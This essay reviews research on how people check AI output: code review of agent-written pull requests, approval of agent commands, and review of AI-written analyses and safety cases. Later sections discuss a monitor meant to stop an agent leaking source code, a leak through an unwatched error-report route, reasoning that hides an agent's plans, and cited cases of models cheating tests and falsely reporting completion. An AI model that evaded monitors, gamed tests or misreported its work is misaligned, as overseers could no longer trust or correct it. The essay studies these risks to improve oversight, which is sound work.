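*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how the effort of objecting, payment and first impressions affect people who check AI output. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this experiment. The 2,784 participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and decided whether each figure was right. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong. They scored participants on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

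Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the rest only had to reject it. Those who had to type corrections rejected fewer figures, so they missed more of the wrong ones but also objected to fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. If a missed error does much more harm than a false objection, this reluctance is harmful even when overall accuracy stays the same.

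Offering half of the participants a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. But the bonus was only £0.75 and went to the most accurate 10%, so it was worth about 7.5 pence to someone with an average chance of winning. A larger bonus might have worked. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants may already have been doing their best.

The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the rest. If correct figures made people complacent, participants who saw three of them first would be expected to check the rest less. Three may be too few to make anyone complacent, and participants may already have had firm opinions about AI.

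Those opinions did predict performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. The more skeptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign people their opinions, so skeptics may simply be more careful in general. Every figure carried an AI label, and without a second group checking the same figures under a human label, the study can't show whether skeptics are stricter only with AI.

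The kind of error affected how often participants caught it far more than having to type a correction did. They caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong type of emission. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for what counted as a company's emissions, even though every screen had a summary of the rules at the bottom. Many people probably looked at these errors without understanding why they were wrong, and neither a bonus nor a shorter session would do much to help them understand.

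No participant had produced or requested any of the figures, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more errors if they had extracted the figures themselves.

### When a check is worth its cost

People who check reliable work less may be making a sensible decision. Let p be the chance that a piece of work has a serious fault, d the chance that a check finds it, L the loss if it gets through, and k the cost of the check. On average, a check pays when

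p × d × L > k

Suppose that checking a function takes an hour and finds 60% of serious faults, and that a missed fault takes 40 hours to fix. If 5% of functions have a serious fault, the check saves an average of 1.2 hours of repairs (0.05 × 0.6 × 40), more than the hour it takes. If 2% do, it saves only 0.48 hours. The check breaks even when about 4.2% of functions have a serious fault. As AI improves, a programmer could reasonably stop doing a check that used to be worthwhile.

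Programmers can also choose how long to check. Suppose that a ten-minute read finds 30% of serious faults. When 2% of functions are faulty, the read saves about 14 minutes on average, which is more than it takes, while the full hour takes longer than it saves. When 5% are faulty, the first ten minutes save 36 minutes and the other fifty save only another 36, so it is again better to stop after ten.

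Wolfe describes a similar rule for picking blueberries. An efficient picker moves to the next bush once the current one yields less than the average for the field, and leaves some berries behind. He warns that the same habit would be dangerous in a radiologist, because a missed tumor does far more harm than a missed berry. In the formula, L is much larger for the tumor, so a long search can be worthwhile even when p is tiny.

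The calculation goes wrong when people misjudge p, which is easy to do because they only know about the faults they find. A programmer who catches 60% of serious faults will see them in 3% of functions when the true share is 5%. Using 3%, they would expect an hour's check to save 0.72 hours and would stop doing it, although it saves 1.2 hours. If they then check less, they will find even fewer faults and may conclude that the AI has improved. A short run of good results can also mislead them. If 5% of functions are faulty, there is a 36% chance that the next 20 are all sound.

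The checker may also have little reason to spend time checking if someone else bears the loss. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong figure lost only a small chance of a bonus, so even a few seconds of typing could outweigh the benefit of objecting.

The formula leaves out the work of producing the function because that work is already done when someone decides whether to check it. But that work can affect the other terms. Oertel and colleagues found that people checked their own code faster and more successfully than code they had never seen. Suppose that 3% of functions have a serious fault, that finding one saves 40 hours, and that an author can find 90% of those faults in half an hour while a newcomer needs an hour to find 67%. The author's check saves an average of 1.08 hours and is worth doing, but the newcomer's isn't, because it saves only 0.8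 hours and takes a full hour.

Both would be acting sensibly, and the newcomer would check less because they had not done the work. The difficulty of checking and low invested effort are therefore not always competing explanations. Researchers could separate them by teaching everyone the code until they can all check it equally quickly and well, then seeing whether those who worked on it still check more.

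## How do programmers check AI-written code in practice?

Programmers who share a codebase usually propose changes through a pull request, a page that shows the lines they want to add or remove. In code review, a colleague reads the change, asks questions or requests corrections, and approves or rejects it. Merging the pull request makes the change part of the shared code.

The person who asked for AI-written code can check it before opening a pull request, and a reviewer can check it afterwards, though neither of them wrote it. The AI is now often a coding agent that can open the pull request itself, so the requester can send code to a reviewer without having read it.

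### Suggestions from a partner and from an AI

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compared programming with a human partner to programming with an AI assistant. Of the 19 students in the study, 12 worked in pairs, with each pair sharing a computer. The other seven each worked with GitHub Copilot and thought aloud. Everyone had 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a small password manager.

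The researchers divided the recordings into episodes in which someone needed or offered a piece of knowledge, and noted how each episode ended. Sometimes the person came to understand the suggestion, and sometimes they accepted it without fully understanding it, with a remark such as "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." Episodes ended in this kind of trust more than twice as often with Copilot as with a human partner. In many of them, the students assumed the code would work and hardly examined it. In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, the professor whose team ran the study, attributes this to "a certain degree of complacency."

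Another possible explanation is that students could ask a human partner about a suggestion they didn't understand, while the version of Copilot in the study had no convenient way to answer questions. Students with Copilot had to work out the suggestion alone or accept it. People working alone also have less reason to say out loud that they have understood something.

The evidence is weak too. The statistical tests treated 336 episodes as independent, although they came from only 13 sessions, so a few trusting students could account for much of the difference. The researchers also did not count how many accepted suggestions were wrong. Some accepted suggestions were useful, such as reminders to save changes to the database.

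Developers can also leave things they know out of their prompts. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched them do security-related tasks with an AI. None put security requirements in their first prompt, even if they had just described the relevant risks. Bappy and colleagues conclude that developers now think about security when they review code instead of when they write it, and that time pressure makes them do so less consistently. The study had no comparison group writing code by hand, so this conclusion rests largely on what the developers said about their work.

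### Approving what an agent does

Programmers also get approval requests while a coding agent works, for example before it runs a command that deletes files. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

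Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits the research on long monitoring and rare targets, but it may have another cause: testers who clicked through quickly, and may have been careless from the start, could have reached the fiftieth request sooner. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, most professional testers should have recognized commands this dangerous if they had read them, so the low rate suggests inattention rather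 than a lack of skill.

Users respond very differently to Claude Code's plans, rejecting 39% of them. A rejection doesn't always mean that the user found a mistake, since some users may have changed their minds or thought of an improvement. But users can easily compare a plan with what they want, whereas judging a command requires knowing what it will do to the system.

An earlier Anthropic study, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users more often let Claude Code run without approving anything by hand. Anthropic cautions that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to suit their preferences. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching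 the work as a whole instead of checking each step. But the higher rate doesn't prove that they watch more closely, because users who have turned approvals off can't stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead.

People who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Heavier use of agents may explain this gap, though it remained when the researchers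 adjusted for how often and how long people had used them.

Half of the respondents also agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Saving effort does seem to affect checking here, since understanding the code would use up some of the time the agent saved.

Requesters do not accept everything, however. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of real use in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into commits (saved versions of a project) and users pushed back in 44% of their exchanges with the agent. Some of the code that did not survive probably failed in ways that requesters could notice by running the program, without reading the code.

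Programmers may also leave the search for mistakes to the agent. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, asked 171 agent users whether the human or the agent should do various tasks. 86% said that only or mainly the human should make the final judgment that a change is ready to ship. For reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems, 36% chose the human, 36% chose the agent and 28% chose a roughly equal split. Someone who makes the final decision but leaves the review to the agent may know little about what they are approving.

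### What reviewers say they do

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Initially, 64.9% trusted AI-written changes less, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted AI-written changes more.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
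| Would block a change while some doubt remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Most often convinced by tests of the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Most often convinced by their own reasoning about critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Ask the author or requester for clarification | 70.9% | 50.0% |
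| Average number of checking methods used | 3.03 | 2.90 |

If reviewers behave as they say, their threshold (c) is lower for AI-written code, so they should stop more bugs but also delay more sound changes. It is less clear whether they are better at telling the two apart. They use about the same number of methods, but they shift toward running and rewriting code, which could reveal bugs that reading would miss.

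More respondents said that their own reasoning convinces them when code is AI-written than when it is human-written, yet fewer said that they step through AI-written code in their heads (46.2%, compared with 56.4% for human-written code). They may have been describing the standard they think they should apply. Asking about both kinds of code side by side also encourages people to report a difference, although every paired question let them report none. In the experiments that changed only whether code was labeled as AI-written or human-written, reviewers' decisions often differed little.

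### What the records show

Pull requests leave a public record on sites such as GitHub, so researchers can compare what reviewers say with what they do. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. AI agents alone reviewed 7,625 of the remaining 12,975. People left recorded reviews on the other 5,350, about 16% of the total.

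Someone may still have looked at the rest, since people who maintain a project can read a change without leaving a comment, as the paper notes. Records also vary by tool. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found review records for 5.4% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 51.2% of those from GitHub Copilot. Copilot is closely integrated with GitHub's review pages, so its users may leave more records there. People who use other agents may do more of their checking before they open the pull request.

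The survey and the records also describe different situations. Rahman and colleagues asked people what they do when they review a pull request, and the respondents' answers could be accurate even if most agent-written pull requests are never reviewed.

More recent records suggest that human review has become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of merged pull requests written by agents in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to nearly 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real, because more pull requests can get a review while each review becomes less thorough.

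The person who reviews AI-written code is often the one who requested it. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who requested the change, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code only if requesters count as independent reviewers. If they count as authors, it gets less. Counting them as independent seems too generous, because they chose the task and usually want the change merged. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites similar evidence that human participants in these reviews are often steering the agent rather than judging its code independently.

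*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined what people write when they do review code, using 278,790 conversations about specific blocks of code in 300 open-source projects. A person began a review of agent-written code in only 6,519 of these conversations. Those were 11.8% longer on average than conversations in which people reviewed human-written code.

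Much of the extra length in longer conversations came from agents replying, so a longer conversation does not necessarily mean closer checking. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to split a change into two pull requests. The agent agreed, then said it could not create pull requests. The reviewer spent effort on that conversation without finding any more bugs.

Reviewers' opening comments were also less often attempts to understand the code, such as asking why a line was there (17% for agent-written code, compared with 31% for human-written code). Reviewers more often just told the agent what to change, without asking a question or pointing out a weakness (32.6% of comments, compared with 11.7% for human-written code). They may have cared less about understanding the code, or they may have expected no useful answer. The data include only changes that drew a comment, so they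 can't show how many people approved changes without commenting.

Agents sometimes review their own code. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent began a review of agent-written code, and in 94% of them the reviewer had also written the code. An agent that misunderstood the task while writing the code may repeat the misunderstanding while reviewing it.

### Why willing reviewers still struggle

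AI can produce code faster than people can read it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agent-written code, and 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes a team with 30 pull requests a day and six reviewers. If a proper review takes an hour, each reviewer would spend five hours a day on reviews. Colleagues who save time by using AI could submit more code, but the reviewers would have no more time to read it.

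That example comes from 1,154 posts in online discussions that contained the phrase "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-made content. People who use the phrase already have a complaint, so the posts can't show how common such workloads are. They are more useful for explaining what reviewers find difficult.

A second difficulty is that AI can write faulty code as neatly as sound code. Human authors often leave signs of haste, such as confusing names or half-finished comments, and a reviewer can look more closely where those appear. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% said it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Passing tests may not help if the AI wrote those too. One developer quoted by Baltes and colleagues described an agent that invented outside services and then created matching imitations of them for its tests.

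Reviewers also can't easily find out what the code was meant to do. Suppose a reviewer notices that a function rounds payments before adding them up. A human author could explain that a bank requires this, or realize that it is a mistake. Someone who got the code from an agent by typing a two-sentence request may not know why it rounds there. The agent can give a reason if asked, but its explanation, like its code, may be plausible but wrong.

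In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 158 people explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve. The most common complaint, from 40.5%, was that the code missed something about the project, such as a business rule that nobody had written down. Unclear intent or doubts about whether the submitter understood the code came up in 29.7% of the answers. One respondent to the survey wrote, "With AI-generated code there's no author intent to appeal to". Plausible but wrong code came up in 29.1% of the answers, and volume in 26.6%.

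Intent is missing partly because the requester did so little work. In one of the discussions that Baltes and colleagues studied, a developer asked the people who submitted a change whether they knew what their code did. They didn't, and the developer refused to approve it. Another developer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". In such cases, the requester has saved effort by leaving the reviewer to work out what the code does.

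### Unwilling or unable to check

A reviewer may approve a function with a rounding bug because they could find the bug but are unwilling to read the code, because they read every line but are unable to spot it, or because they are willing and able to check but have 40 other functions to read before the end of the day. The pull request record might look the same in all three cases.

Agarwal and colleagues collected practitioners' explanations of how these causes fit together. They used language models to sort 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a causal model by hand with 26 factors, including review load, review thoroughness and reviewer skill, and 67 links between them. Their central claim is that whether AI makes software better or worse depends on how much expertise a team's reviewers have and how the team organizes reviews.

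The model describes opinions rather than measured behavior, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of the texts promote products and that AI may have written some of them. The model is mainly useful for suggesting what to test. One of its factors is comprehension debt, the understanding of its own code that a team fails to build up. A team that skims reviews in a busy month might understand less of its code the next month, and then be unable to check changes even if it were willing to spend the time.

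The evidence points to both inattention and lack of knowledge. Anthropic's testers mostly seem to have been inattentive, but a reviewer who doesn't know a project's unwritten rules can't find a violation by trying harder. Some people approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. They have both problems, and a survey can't show which matters more.

An experiment could test whether reviewers miss bugs because they lack time, willingness or ability. Some reviewers would check AI-written changes with planted bugs under their usual workload, and others would get ample paid time. If people found certain bugs only with the extra time and pay, workload or unwillingness would be the likely reason. Bugs that they missed either way would suggest inability. A third group could also get a page in which the requester had worked out how the function should behave. If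 that group caught a bug the others missed, such as a rounding error, the requester's effort would have improved someone else's checking.

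## What does the evidence imply for AI-written analyses and safety cases?

A programmer can test an AI-written function by running it, but an AI-written analysis usually has no equivalent test, so checking it relies heavily on the checker's own reasoning. A manager who doubts a report on why sales fell, for example, can look up the figures, but the conclusion also depends on judgments about which figures matter and what else could explain the drop. Checkers usually begin this reasoning after they have read the AI's answer.

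### Judging an answer after reading it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favor information that fits what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge AI answers to questions outside their expertise. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

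In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions. For each one, they made a guess, discussed it with a chatbot, and answered again. Before the discussion, half also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of the freelancers also got an AI-written list of points to look up. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers.

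| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **First study** | |
| People's first guesses | 55% |
| After talking to the chatbot | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and talking to the chatbot | 73% |
| **Second study** | |
| Online research without AI | 73% |
| AI's answer and online research | 74% |
| AI's answer, list of points and online research | 73% |
| **AI alone, both studies** | 75% |

On average, participants in both studies would have done at least as well by accepting every answer the AI gave.

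In the first study, each participant got one question that the chatbot had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. People reached the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases. In 20 of the 72, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, or about a fifth of all 192 cases, questioning the chatbot exposed the mistake, because people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies.

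People who had read arguments for both answers did better on these questions. The published averages suggest a gain of roughly 16 percentage points, assuming both groups did equally well when the AI was right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so another study should confirm it. Reading both arguments also made people less confident in the AI, which was usually right, so the probabilities they gave for their answers were less accurate overall. That tradeoff is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than doubting a right one.

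In the second study, online research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of people promised $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. This mistake is easy to make with a long answer. If one of ten statements is false, someone who checks four at random has a 60% chance of missing the false one.

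Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation, because the AI may have made mistakes on questions where online sources are also misleading. Careful research could then have raised people's confidence too. But two of the ten people who worked without AI scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 who had seen its answers. Two others scored only 50% and 58%. Scores were much closer together among people who saw the AI's answers, as we would expect if most of them usually accepted those answers.

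The freelancers each spent about 16 hours on research, so their problem was not simply a lack of checking. But they had not produced or requested the answers, and the study can't show whether people who first did their own analysis would have found more of the AI's mistakes.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging. People working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the AI were right less often. They suspect that participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the AI's. This strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, so the strategy's advantage has probably shrunk.

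### Finishing work that was not worth finishing

An analysis can be correct and still not be worth doing. The economist Joshua Gans describes spending 2025 using AI throughout his research and finishing papers as quickly as possible. He skipped the usual discussions with colleagues and sent papers to journals once he was satisfied. He checked the mathematics carefully, but weak ideas still got through, and so did claims about people's behavior that the mathematics did not fully support.

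Gans thinks difficulty used to filter his ideas, because when a project became hard, he had to ask whether it was worth continuing. AI removed many of those moments, so he finished papers on subjects such as waiting at the airport and leaving a theater. He did not learn that the papers were not very significant until journal referees told him.

The work left to him also seems to have affected his judgment. He writes that he overrated these papers because the problems were fairly difficult and he was pleased with himself for solving them. That resembles effort justification, one explanation for the IKEA effect. A requester could therefore do enough work to become fond of an idea but too little to notice that it is weak.

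Gans reports that when a paper claimed too much, usually only one referee noticed, but one always did. He could not have known about mistakes that every referee missed. Suppose a paper has three referees and each independently has a 30% chance of noticing such a mistake. About two-thirds of the mistakes that were caught would be caught by only one referee, which would fit his experience, but about a third of all such mistakes would get past all three.

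This is one person's account, and Gans reduced his colleagues' involvement as well as his own effort, so either change could explain why weak papers got through. He now plans to wait at least a month before releasing a paper so that he can reassess it.

### What the reviewer of a safety case has to check

A safety case has three basic parts, which Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe as a claim, some evidence, and an argument that links them. Suppose an AI company wants to use a coding agent on its own software. Part of the safety case might look like this:

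| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will not leak the company's source code. |
| Argument | The agent rarely tries to send code to outsiders, and a monitor blocks it when it does. |
| Evidence from tests | The agent made no attempt in 2,000 test sessions. |
| Evidence about the monitor | The monitor blocked 97 of 100 attempts staged by testers. |

A complete safety case arranges many such claims in a tree under the main claim that the system is safe for its intended use. A safety case can be very long. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

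The reviewer has to check whether the evidence supports the claim. If the agent had no internet access during the tests, it could not have sent code to anyone, and the 2,000 sessions show very little. Even realistic tests may not be enough, because an agent that attempts a leak in one session out of 670 would still have a 5% chance of making no attempts in 2,000 sessions. At that rate, a company running 10,000 sessions a day could expect about 15 attempts a day. A monitor that misses 3% of them would let one through about every two days.

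The evidence may also be less independent than it looks. Suppose the tests and the monitor's results each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If these risks are independent, the chance that both are misleading is 1%. But suppose the testers and the monitor both rely on the agent's written reasoning to tell what it is trying to do, and there is a 5% chance that this reasoning hides the agent's plans. If that accounts for half of each risk, the chance that both are misleading rises to a little over 5%. The results could look equally convincing in either case, so the reviewer has to know how the company obtained them.

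Finally, the safety case may leave out a hazard. For example, the agent might copy source code into an error report on a public website that the monitor doesn't watch. The code would then leak even if every statement about the tests and the monitor were true. A reviewer who read each line and checked each figure would find nothing wrong unless they thought of error reports themselves.

### Hazards missing from an AI's draft

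A hazard missing from a safety case should be harder for a reviewer to notice than a false statement, because there is no text to question. Direct experimental evidence for this in safety cases is hard to find, however. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) offers a theory of why the problem could get worse when an AI writes the first draft of a hazard analysis, which lists the ways a system could cause harm.

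Siddique gives the example of a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI might list mechanical failures and collisions but overlook how someone with dementia would respond to a warning signal. Engineers who start from that list may look for more hazards of the same kinds. They may also spend most of their time checking the listed hazards because that work has a clear end, unlike the search for missing ones. They may doubt any new hazard they think of because the AI did not include it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole analysis.

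In Siddique's model, these effects multiply. If each of the four left engineers with 80% of their remaining ability to find hazards, they would end up with about 41% of their original ability. These figures are only illustrative. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking what the AI wrote. The support for this estimate is general research on automation bias, not measurements of engineers doing hazard analysis.

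Studies of AI-assisted hazard analysis have more often examined the quality of the drafts. Siddique reports that Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's responses. Qi and colleagues tested four models on industrial hazard scenarios and judged only 19% to 37% of the scenarios valid. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions ChatGPT-4 identified. Current models would probably do better, but a draft with fewer wrong entries may still omit just as many hazards.

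Effort could be especially useful with AI-written safety cases because it can give people something to check the draft against, which they wouldn't have if they had only written a two-sentence request. For example, an engineer who spends an afternoon listing hazards before seeing the AI's draft can then look for hazards on their own list that the AI may have missed.

### The Nimrod safety case

People accepted faulty safety cases long before AI could write them. On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an official investigation, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during the refueling and that a hot pipe had ignited it. Design flaws had made such a fire possible for decades.

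The Nimrod's safety case, finished the year before the accident, should have identified the danger. The defense company BAE Systems carried out the first two of its three phases. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The hot-pipe hazard was among them. BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how much work remained.

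Haddon-Cave concluded that the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft had "outsourced its thinking". The team gave the project to a relatively junior person and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team then did the third phase itself and rated the fire hazard as tolerable.

It mattered who took part in writing the safety case. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. They knew the aircraft best and had the most to lose if it was unsafe. He recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write safety cases themselves, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

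The speech also cites a report for an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, which argued that employees who help write a safety case feel ownership of it and become more committed to its arguments. That commitment could lead them to follow its safety rules more carefully, but it could also make them slower to admit that one of the arguments is wrong.

We can't tell from the accident how much low effort contributed to the failure. BAE hid the unfinished work, the ministry was making large budget cuts, and many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so a long record without a similar disaster could have made the faults in this safety case easier to miss. Doing the work didn't guarantee close attention either, because the ministry's team misjudged the fire hazard in the phase it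 carried out itself. We also have no comparison with safety cases that people accepted just as carelessly but that never led to an accident.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the problem goes beyond badly written safety cases. In the abstract of *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who have to make that argument are likely to look for evidence in its favor. According to Andrew Rae's summary of her concern, regulators, who should act as adversaries, come to share the outlook of the people presenting the evidence. Ladkin (2014) quotes Rae's message in *NYTimes*, a thread on a system safety mailing list.

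Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation don't suffer badly from the same bias. A message in a related thread argues that people who assess documents should be equally prone to it whether or not the documents are part of a safety case. If so, regulators could still be too easily persuaded, but replacing safety cases with another kind of report would not help.

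The dispute was partly about the definition of confirmation bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), Leveson objected that Ladkin's definition was much narrower than the one psychologists use. Ladkin did accept that people may believe a safety case because it is long and because "that was a huge amount of work by dedicated and honest people", which resembles the effort heuristic. An AI can write 500 pages with little human work, so length is no longer a sign that anyone thought carefully about the system, though it may still impress reviewers.

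Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case without this bias.

One remedy is to have reviewers try to defeat the argument, which is the last stage of an established review method described by Yu and colleagues. A reviewer can present evidence that a claim is false, such as a session in which the agent leaked code, or show that the evidence doesn't support the claim, for example because the tests had no internet access. This gives reviewers a reason to look for problems even if they expect the system to be safe.

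The experiments by Recchia and colleagues give this idea limited support. People who read arguments for both answers did better when the AI was wrong, but the AI-written list of points to look up did not help. Experts thought only about 40% of those points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. An opponent who raises weak objections may use up the reviewer's time without exposing the real fault. Habli and colleagues found almost no rigorous research on whether safety cases make systems safer.

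### Wrong conclusions without deception

AI companies may soon depend on AI for much of the evidence in their safety cases. One proposal is for each generation of AI agents to research how to align the next (make it behave as people intend). *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

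The argument starts with how hard the work is to judge. Researchers can't safely find out whether a powerful AI would cause a disaster by giving it the chance, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and decide what it implies. Experts can disagree about these decisions or share a mistaken view. Later experiments expose such mistakes in many sciences, but here a company might discover the mistake only after it had released a dangerous system.

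Human researchers face the same difficulty, but Bowkis and colleagues think that mistakes in AI research will be harder to find. An AI may make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. It may use arguments that people can't follow, or produce more research than they can read. Many copies of one model may also share a blind spot. In one of the paper's examples, ten studies suggest that a new AI is safe, but they all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes all ten studies misleading, ten more studies of the same kind can't bring the risk below 5%.

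The paper also describes how training can make an AI's mistakes harder to catch. When people reward an AI for research they approve of, it learns to avoid the mistakes they notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones they don't notice. Suppose an AI's research contains 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would catch 70. If training removes 60 of those 70 and none of the other 30, reviewers will catch only 10 of the remaining 40, or 25%.

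In this example, though, 30 mistakes get past the reviewers both before and after training. Their detection rate falls only because the easy mistakes are gone. The danger grows if training also teaches the AI to make wrong conclusions more convincing, or if reviewers relax because they see fewer mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues make their argument without running an experiment, but they cite signs of the problem in existing models. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of cases GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Ordinary tasks provide less incentive for either behavior, and people can often catch both now. No one has tested whether reviewers will miss a larger share of mistakes in AI research than in human research.

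If Bowkis and colleagues are right, more effort from requesters would help with only some of these mistakes. Someone who designed the experiments might remember that all ten studies used the same theory. But that person would be no more able than anyone else to question a theory their whole field accepts, and might be more attached to it.

### Letting an AI review the safety case

Yu and colleagues tested whether AI could take over some of the reviewing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as instructions. The models found and described some problems in safety cases and similar documents from healthcare, the car industry and computing, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. But some of their comments were invented or too general to be useful, and the researchers concluded that people still needed to refine the reviews.

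All four models are now old. The study also scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, which don't measure what share of serious flaws a model would find. An AI reviewer might be especially good at tedious checks, such as whether each of 400 documents contains the result that the safety case attributes to it. It would be less useful for catching errors that come from a blind spot it shares with the AI that wrote the safety case.

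Yu and colleagues note that authors often assume human reviewers know the system as well as they do, when most know much less. Reviewers who have to piece together an argument from hundreds of pages may mainly check the document's presentation. As with code, someone who had an AI write the document from a short prompt may be unable to explain it to them.

None of this research varied how much effort reviewers or requesters had put into a safety case and then counted the flaws they found. Such an experiment would be difficult because, as Siddique points out, five experienced engineers can analyze the same system in five different but reasonable ways. Researchers could address this by having experts agree on a set of serious hazards and then removing some from the document. They could then compare how many of the missing hazards were noticed by people who had first worked on their own hazard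 list and by people who had only requested the document.

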